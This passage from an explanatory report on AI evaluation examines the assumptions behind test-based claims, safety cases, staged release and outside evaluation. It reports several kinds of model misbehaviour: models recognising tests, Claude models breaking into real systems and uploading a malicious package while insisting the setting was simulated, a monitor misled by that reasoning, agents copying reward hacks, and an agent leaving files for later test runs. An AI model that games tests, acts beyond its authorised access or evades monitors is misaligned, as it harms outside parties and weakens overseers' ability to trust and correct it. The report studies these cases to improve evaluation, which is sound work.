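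Some systems change without an update. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that store their experiences and reuse them in later tasks. All the stored experiences came from harmless tasks, but the agents soon did worse on safety tests, and none returned to its starting level. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes how this could happen to a coding agent. After weeks of routine work with a company's services, its memory is full of examples of handling login details, and it may no longer hide them when it writes a simple script. A test of a newly installed agent would miss this, so evaluators should also test copies that have been in use for a while.

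Users change the system too, by deciding what to tell it and how long to let it run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents four scientific tasks under 432 combinations of settings, with five runs of each. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others didn't, even with the same settings. The information the agent received mattered more than its time limit or the size of the model. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. A score from one set-up and one run is therefore a poor guide to what another user will get.

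### The cases stay the same

The same criteria also require cases to keep coming from the same distribution. Suppose a program misreads 1% of adults' X-rays and 10% of children's. If one patient in ten is a child, its overall error rate is 1.9%. If the hospital opens a children's ward and children become half of its patients, the overall rate rises to 5.5%, even though the program's error rate for each group hasn't changed.

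The hospital could have predicted this by reweighting its test results, the method that Wu and colleagues used for hospitals with different patients. But reweighting works only for kinds of cases that the evaluator has already tested, and people may respond to a system by doing something new. Facchini describes an example from ride-sharing. Researchers had found that drivers discriminated when they chose which requests to accept. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, a 2021 study no longer found discrimination in acceptances, but found that drivers discriminated when they cancelled rides they had already accepted. An evaluator who had kept testing only acceptances would have concluded that the problem was gone.

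It can also be hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the system or from the cases it handles. *Remembering More, Risking More* reports that an agent's behaviour shifted over time because the emails it received changed, not because its memory grew. An evaluator can separate the two causes by giving the same questions to the agent and to a fresh copy without its memories.

Low regret doesn't require cases to stay stable over time, so it may be a better criterion than last year's error rate for a system that gets quick feedback.

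### The system behaves alike when tested and when used

Every claim that relies on test results needs this assumption, even the modest claim that nobody has yet found a fault. The assumption is doubtful for language models because they can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. For a random pair with one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

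These figures measure an ability that a model may have but not act on. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening models' internal signs of recognising a test changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another team found that adding remarks about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

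Evaluators may be unable to draw conclusions from good results when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at another. The model rarely misbehaved, but Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

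Making tests more realistic helps. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding tool and had GPT-6 Astra and an older model redo the last step of each, with simulated tools. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for the older model. When another AI model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. But the replays were not fully realistic. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from a mix of models.

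### When a model treats the real world as a test

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents describes how Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Evaluators mostly worry about a different problem, that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use.

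In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was simulated.

In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning the model from points in the original record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to think the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the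 model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise. In reruns, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed this rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Experiments like these are better evidence of why a model acts as it does than the model's own explanation.

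Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

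Part of the remedy is to monitor deployed systems, but a monitor can also be misled. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal. When given only the actions, without the reasoning, the program flagged about half of them.

### Errors are independent across copies

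The rule of three and Condorcet's argument for majority votes both require independent errors, and copies of one model may share even more mistakes than different models do. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target in all four separate runs of an exercise. These were not four independent failures, because the same confusing name caused all of them.

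Agents that can see each other's work may also copy mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and would reject correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

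| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last row suggests that catching a cheat isn't enough if other agents can still read it. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see six neighbours' latest code. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

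Suppose an agent working alone cheats once in 1,000 tasks. If 16 such agents worked independently, an evaluator would expect 0.016 cheats per round. But if all of them see any accepted cheat and 94% copy it, the expected number in the next round is about 0.24, or 15 times as many. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this increase, however many tests the evaluator ran.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Every task was also a programming problem with one faulty test, and the results varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

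Evaluators can respond by testing whole teams and counting each team as one trial. Warnings from honest agents also reduce cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings helped much less once the record included an accepted cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### The forecast does not change the outcome

Calibration and the Brier score assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome. This is true of weather forecasts, but a research funder acts on its adviser's forecasts. A project given a high chance of success gets money and good staff, which make it more likely to succeed. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, a term from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

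Suppose a project's chance of success is 20%, plus half of whatever the adviser forecasts:

| Forecast | Actual chance of success | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.28 |

Only a forecast of 40% turns out to be right. An adviser that starts at 80% and keeps adjusting to the latest results would move to 60%, then 50%, then 45%, gradually approaching 40%. But the adviser gets the best Brier score by forecasting 0%, because projects without money fail more predictably. A score that normally rewards honest forecasts therefore rewards the adviser for ruining the projects. A developer who trained the adviser on its Brier score could produce this behaviour unintentionally.

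Sometimes no forecast can be right because people act on it. Suppose health officials act whenever the forecast chance of an epidemic is above 50%, and that this reduces the chance from 90% to 10%. The chance is then 10% if the forecast is above 50%, and 90% otherwise. Choosing forecasts at random, as Foster and Vohra's ignorant forecaster does, wouldn't help, because their proof requires that whoever controls the outcome can't see the day's forecast first.

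Regret also becomes harder to interpret, because the outcomes might have been different if people had followed the adviser the system is compared with.

This effect is difficult to measure because nobody sees what would have happened after a different forecast. The funder could learn something about it by keeping a random sample of forecasts sealed until the results are known, and by funding a few low-ranked projects chosen at random. Both would cost money, and for ten-year forecasts the answer would still take ten years.

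### The proxy keeps its meaning

Benchmark scores, surrogates and pass marks are proxies, useful only while they track what the evaluator cares about. Trying to raise a proxy can break that link. Suppose an hour of work on a system's real skill raises its score by 1 point, while an hour on the quirks of the test raises it by 3. As long as nobody is aiming for a high score, differences in score mostly reflect skill. Once developers compete on the score, they have a reason to work on the quirks instead, and ten hours of that work adds 30 points without helping users.

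*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AI agents that write programs to control simulated robots. After each batch of attempts, a second AI model turned the experience into reusable code. In one version of the experiment, this second model could read the benchmark's exact success criteria, while in the other it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

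On 16 of the tasks, the criteria didn't match the instructions. One required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses, although the instructions never mentioned this. Huang and colleagues rewrote the criteria for these tasks to match the instructions, and judged the same attempts both ways:

| Criteria used to judge the attempts | Success after reading the original criteria | Success without reading them |
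|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6% | 27.8% |
| Rewritten to match the instructions | 45.0% | 47.2% |

The lead of almost 24 points disappeared, so it had come from knowing the criteria. On nine tasks whose criteria already matched the instructions, reading them made little difference (80.6% against 83.3%). Huang and colleagues wrote the new criteria themselves, but they checked every changed verdict by hand and found no mistakes. Knowing about the blue button is useful if users want it pressed twice, but then the instructions should say so.

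Other evaluators can copy this method by judging the same outputs against a second set of criteria that fits the task equally well and that the developer hasn't seen. The method stops working if the developer starts optimising for the second set too.

### Outcomes are final and mistakes can be undone

An evaluator who counts successes assumes that they will remain successes. This may be false for an AI agent that acts through other software. The agent might schedule an email for Monday, place an order that the seller later cancels, or leave a program running.

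*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) shows that an agent's score can depend on when the run is scored and whether other runs share the same service. In the first test, the researchers replayed fixed actions in which an agent asked a service to change a value, which the service did either at once or up to a quarter of a second later. Scoring each run as soon as the agent stopped gave 50 successes in 200 trials, while waiting for the service to finish gave 200. In the second test, pairs of runs shared the service, and the first run changed the result of the second in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own data.

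Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, so these figures don't show how common the problem is, but it does occur in practice. They cite a report by the AI Security Institute that one agent left behind instructions and files, which agents in later test runs found and used, so those runs were no longer independent trials.

They propose that evaluators record a final success or failure only after dealing with every remaining effect that could change the result. An evaluator can deal with an effect by blocking it, following it until it ends, or showing that it is too small to matter. Otherwise the result should be "unresolved". Runs that can affect each other should count as one larger trial, unless the analysis accounts for their influence on each other.

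Even a final outcome can cause trouble if it is permanent, because many guarantees for learning agents hold only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, and real tasks don't always allow that. In the fourth incident that Anthropic describes, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target machine unreachable, so no further attempt could succeed. The model tried to abandon the task, but another set-up error prevented this, and it went on to break into an outside system. Engineers can restore a test machine to its earlier state, but they can't do that for the company whose user account Opus 4.7 deleted.

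Permanent failures also distort the records that evaluators use later. Suppose 1,000 firms install an AI agent. Each month, it irreversibly destroys the data of 2% of the firms still using it, and those firms then stop using it. After a year, about 785 firms remain. A survey of current users would find no such losses, although more than 200 firms had suffered one. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to follow every firm that installed the agent. Developers can reduce the damage by requiring a person's approval before an agent does anything it can't reverse.

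### Why incident records may not measure capability

Companies and regulators collect a lot of information about the failures of deployed AI systems. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that these records often can't support comparisons between systems, though evaluators may be tempted to treat them as another test. Their example is self-driving cars. California has collected reports of *disengagements*, in which a car on a test drive leaves self-driving mode, and a national regulator collects crash reports.

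These records can mislead in several ways:

- *The event may not reflect the ability.* A company that tells its test drivers to take over early will report more disengagements, even if its cars are safer.
- *A count ignores how much the system was used.* A company with 30 crashes in 10 million miles has more crashes than one with 10 in a million miles, but less than a third of the crash rate.
- *Conditions differ.* A rate from quiet suburban roads can't be compared directly with one from a city centre.
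- *Companies notice different things.* One with better sensors may report minor bumps that another never detects.

The same problems apply to other AI systems. If an AI medical assistant receives five complaints a month, it may be very reliable, or its patients may be unable to recognise bad advice.

Lin and colleagues propose that before evaluators use such data, they write an *evaluation contract* stating which ability they want to compare, which events count, how much use each system had and under what conditions, who collected the data, and what the comparison is. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers specify much of this, but they depend on the company's own mileage data. Lin and colleagues accept that outsiders often can't do such a study without a company's data, and ask for open methods and independent repetition where possible.

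### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Criteria that rely on it | What breaks it | Partial repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays fixed | Rule of three, Hoeffding's inequality, PAC learning | Updates, memory, different settings | Compare versions on the same cases and retest after changes |
| The cases stay the same | The same three, and surrogates | New users and tasks, people who adapt | Reweight known groups and keep sampling new cases |
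| The system behaves alike in tests and in use | Every claim based on tests | Models that recognise tests, or mistake real use for one | Replay real tasks and monitor actions in use |
| Errors are independent | Rule of three, majority votes | Shared flaws, agents that copy each other | Test whole teams and count each as one trial |
| The forecast does not change the outcome | Calibration, Brier score, regret | People who act on forecasts | Keep a random sample of forecasts sealed |
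| The proxy keeps its meaning | Benchmark scores, surrogates | Developers or systems that optimise for it | Judge the same outputs by unseen criteria |
| Outcomes are final and mistakes can be undone | Success counts, guarantees for learning agents | Delayed effects, permanent damage | Report unresolved cases and follow every user |
| Recorded incidents reflect ability | Comparisons of failure rates in use | Different amounts of use, conditions and reporting | State the terms of the comparison in advance |

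## What should a defensible claim of success contain?

A hospital's decision to use an X-ray program will always rest on some assumptions. The hospital can write them down next to the evidence, so that other people can see what the decision depends on and notice when an assumption no longer holds.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The hospital might claim that the program is acceptable as a first reader of adults' chest films, as long as a radiologist also reads every film within a day. This claim would need at least three supporting claims: the program misses at most 2% of pneumonias, a day's delay rarely harms the patients whose pneumonia is missed, and staff will notice if the program gets worse. A test on 2,000 films supports only the first. Someone who disagrees with the hospital can point to the supporting claim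 they doubt.

Safety cases for advanced AI are harder to support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about whether a model tries to subvert the people who control it:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
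3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. If the company's monitors have an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, a model that has made three attempts still has a one-in-eight chance of a clean record.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish every assumption behind their evaluations and justify it to outside experts. They list ten, including these six:

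| Assumption | How it could fail | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way the system could cause harm | The system finds a way nobody thought of | Perhaps for misuse by people, but much harder for a system acting on its own |
| A system that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task | There is another way to do the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for a system acting on its own |
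| Evaluators have brought out the system's abilities | They lack the right methods, or the system deliberately does badly | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for a system acting on its own |
| Milder abilities appear before dangerous ones, as a warning | Both appear together | Not at present |
| The warning comes early enough to act on | Abilities jump between one test and the next | Not at present |
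| Evaluators can forecast what future models will do | A new technique changes the trend | Not yet, because evaluators have no track record |

The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a security firm asks a burglar to pick a house's front-door lock to test whether he could get in. If he fails, the house is safe only if he also can't climb through a window.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could halt development if a developer's justifications for its assumptions are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want those assumptions to hold "with very high probability". But they also say that developers can't currently justify several of them. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to stop work on every high-risk system whose safety case relied on the unjustified assumptions.

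A rule nobody can meet doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. This is a good reason not to use the rule to compare developers, but it doesn't make the assumptions any safer. If a wrong assumption could lead to a catastrophe, the lack of a justification may be a good reason to stop. When mistakes are small and reversible, the developer can often make a narrower claim instead. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are worth running without these justifications, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

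A published list of assumptions also includes only those that someone noticed, so it would not have helped the assessor who read ten safety studies without realising that they all relied on one theory.

### The parts of a claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a paper that finds less of a protein in treated cells and claims that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. The measurement may be correct, but the treated cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster.

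For AI systems that people can't fully check in the short run, a defensible claim needs seven parts:

- *The task family.* The claim should state which cases and which versions of the system it covers. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a claim about two Claude models that Anthropic extended to future models only within a specified scope.
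- *The criterion.* "Accurate" is too vague. "Misses at most 2% of pneumonias in adults" is specific enough to test.
- *The evidence.* This includes the number of cases, how many of them were independent, and any missing results.
- *The assumptions.* Each needs a reason to believe it, or an admission that there isn't one.
- *What would refute the claim.* The hospital could agree in advance to withdraw its claim if the program misses 16 or more of the next 500 confirmed pneumonias. If the true rate is 2% or less, this has less than a 5% chance of happening.
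- *An expiry date.* A claim that no public AI system can do a certain task should expire within months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year.
- *Changes that require a new test.* These might include a new model, new instructions, access to new tools, or a new group of users.

A claim can be true even if the evidence offered for it is inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that a staff survey used in the argument provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the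 report alone.

Many claims are not yet clear enough to check in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so it may be too early to talk about auditing them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside evaluations around such claims, which would give companies a reason to write them.

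### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a developer first lets a few people use a system under close supervision, then loosens the supervision as good results accumulate. Evaluation therefore continues during use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that AI governance needs ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests, and that existing law already provides the authority for it.

Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a physician checks its work less closely as it treats more patients. The rule of three shows how much evidence each stage would provide if the physician found no errors:

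| Patients | What a physician checks | Highest plausible error rate at the end of the stage (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | About 0.6% |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

An error that the physician corrects in the first stage still counts as an error by the AI. If the physician found one error among the 500 patients, the upper bound would be about 0.95%.

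The stages also limit the harm from mistakes. After 100 patients without an error, the true rate could still be 3%, in which case about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. That may be acceptable for a cream that patients can stop using, but not for a drug that can kill in a single dose.

These checks could still miss several kinds of harm:

- *Rare reactions.* If one patient in 10,000 has a severe allergic reaction, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 will.
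- *Delayed effects.* A physician who reviews a decision the next day can't see a rash that starts three weeks later. Someone would have to follow up with the patients.
- *Shared mistakes.* If the physician sees only the information the AI collected, both may mistake another skin condition for acne.
- *Patients wrongly turned away.* In the first stage the physician approves prescriptions, so a patient who should have received one but didn't may go unnoticed.
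- *Harm to other people.* Antibiotic creams can encourage resistant bacteria. If the list includes them, every prescription could look reasonable while the total is too high.

The weekly sample can also be slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and the physician checks 20 of them. If a fault starts to affect 1% of patients, the sample has about an 18% chance each week of including at least one affected patient. On average, the physician would find the fault after five or six weeks, when it had affected about 50 patients. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would take about a year to find and would also affect about 50 patients. To reduce that number, the physician has to check a larger share of patients.

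All these figures assume that the system stays the same. If the developer replaced the model after patient 300, the physician would have checked 300 patients for the old version and only 200 for the new one. If the physician found no errors, the upper bound for the new version would be 1.5%, not 0.6%. A careful plan would therefore include a return to an earlier stage after a major update.

### What outside evaluators could conclude in 2026

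Outsiders often can't check a developer's claims because the evidence is confidential, and they may also see a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses risks that arise while the company uses it internally, and can't show whether the company's monitoring covers all of that use.

Anthropic has started to give METR the kind of access its own employees have. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators can see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

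METR used deep access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the reason.

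Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

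The result remained uncertain despite the access. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

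If an estimate's plausible range includes values both above and below two, it cannot settle whether a company has passed a threshold of exactly two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its Risk Report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic would have told readers more by publishing the estimate with its range than by saying "not yet".

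Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind one central finding, that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further.

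Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. Access lets evaluators look for evidence, but they may not find any that settles the question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Evaluators with less access can sometimes publish more of their reasoning. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and saw much less of the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, so readers could see all of it.

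Someone who can't see the evidence has to judge METR by its methods, independence and past results. Mowshowitz mentions that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is reassuring because it means the team wasn't simply confirming its own view. The conclusion is still weaker evidence for the public than for METR, because outsiders can't check the hidden part of the argument for mistakes.

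Other companies' evaluators may have less access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements give assessors less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

### A model claim for the ten-year adviser

The research funder doesn't need confidential data to test its AI adviser, because it can ask the questions itself. Suppose it asks 200 new questions every two weeks, and the answers to five rounds of 30-day questions arrive during the three-month trial. With invented results, its claim might read:

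- *Task family.* This claim covers yes-or-no questions about public economic, energy and health statistics, with answers due in 30 days. It does not cover longer forecasts, rankings of research directions, or events that our own decisions could affect.
- *Criterion.* The adviser's average Brier score is at least 0.02 lower (better) than the score from forecasting the past base rate for each type of question.
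- *Evidence.* We scored all 1,000 questions. The adviser's advantage in the five rounds was 0.02, 0.07, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05, an average of 0.05. Counting each round as one result, the 95% confidence interval is 0.027 to 0.073.
- *Assumptions.* We assume that future questions will resemble these, that the adviser will perform the same after the trial, and that results vary independently between rounds. The last assumption is the weakest, because the 30-day periods overlap and one market crash could affect several rounds.
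- *Refutation.* We will score the next five rounds too, and withdraw this claim if the adviser's average advantage in them is below zero.
- *Expiry.* This claim expires six months after the trial. By then we will have about a dozen more rounds of results.
- *New test.* We will repeat the trial if the developer changes the model, its instructions, its search tools or its memory, or if we want to use it for other kinds of question.

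The confidence interval uses the standard deviation between rounds, which is about 0.0187:

0.05 ± 2.78 × 0.0187 / √5 ≈ 0.05 ± 0.023

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the funder has only five results from which to estimate how much rounds vary. Treating the 1,000 questions as independent could make the interval much too narrow. The refutation rule is unlikely to reject a good adviser by chance. If the true advantage is 0.02 and later rounds vary as much as these did, the average of five rounds has about a 1% chance of falling below zero.

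The claim leaves out 90-day forecasts because only those made in the first few days of the trial can be checked before it ends. One round doesn't show how much the results would vary.

### The claim that three months cannot support

The trial can't support either half of the stronger claim the developer would probably prefer: "The adviser forecasts events ten years ahead better than human experts, and it identifies the research directions that will achieve the most." The funder has no scored ten-year forecasts and no results from the recommended research directions.

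Even the much weaker claim that the adviser's ten-year forecasts beat the base rate would depend on the untested assumption that its advantage lasts. Perfect scores on all 1,000 questions would not change this. If the funder thinks the advice is worth the cost, it may still decide to consult the adviser about the next decade, but it should describe that decision as a judgement rather than a test result.

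The funder can start collecting evidence by recording the ten-year forecasts now, but scoring them early could reward the wrong adviser. Suppose the funder asks whether each of 100 events will happen by 2036, and 40 eventually do. By 2028, perhaps ten have happened and the other 90 questions are still open, so every answer so far is "yes". On those ten, an adviser who gave every event a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, while one who correctly said 40% would score 0.36. In 2036, their scores on all 100 would be 0.49 and 0.24. The funder should therefore also ask for the chance that each event happens by the end of 2028, and score all 100 of those forecasts then.
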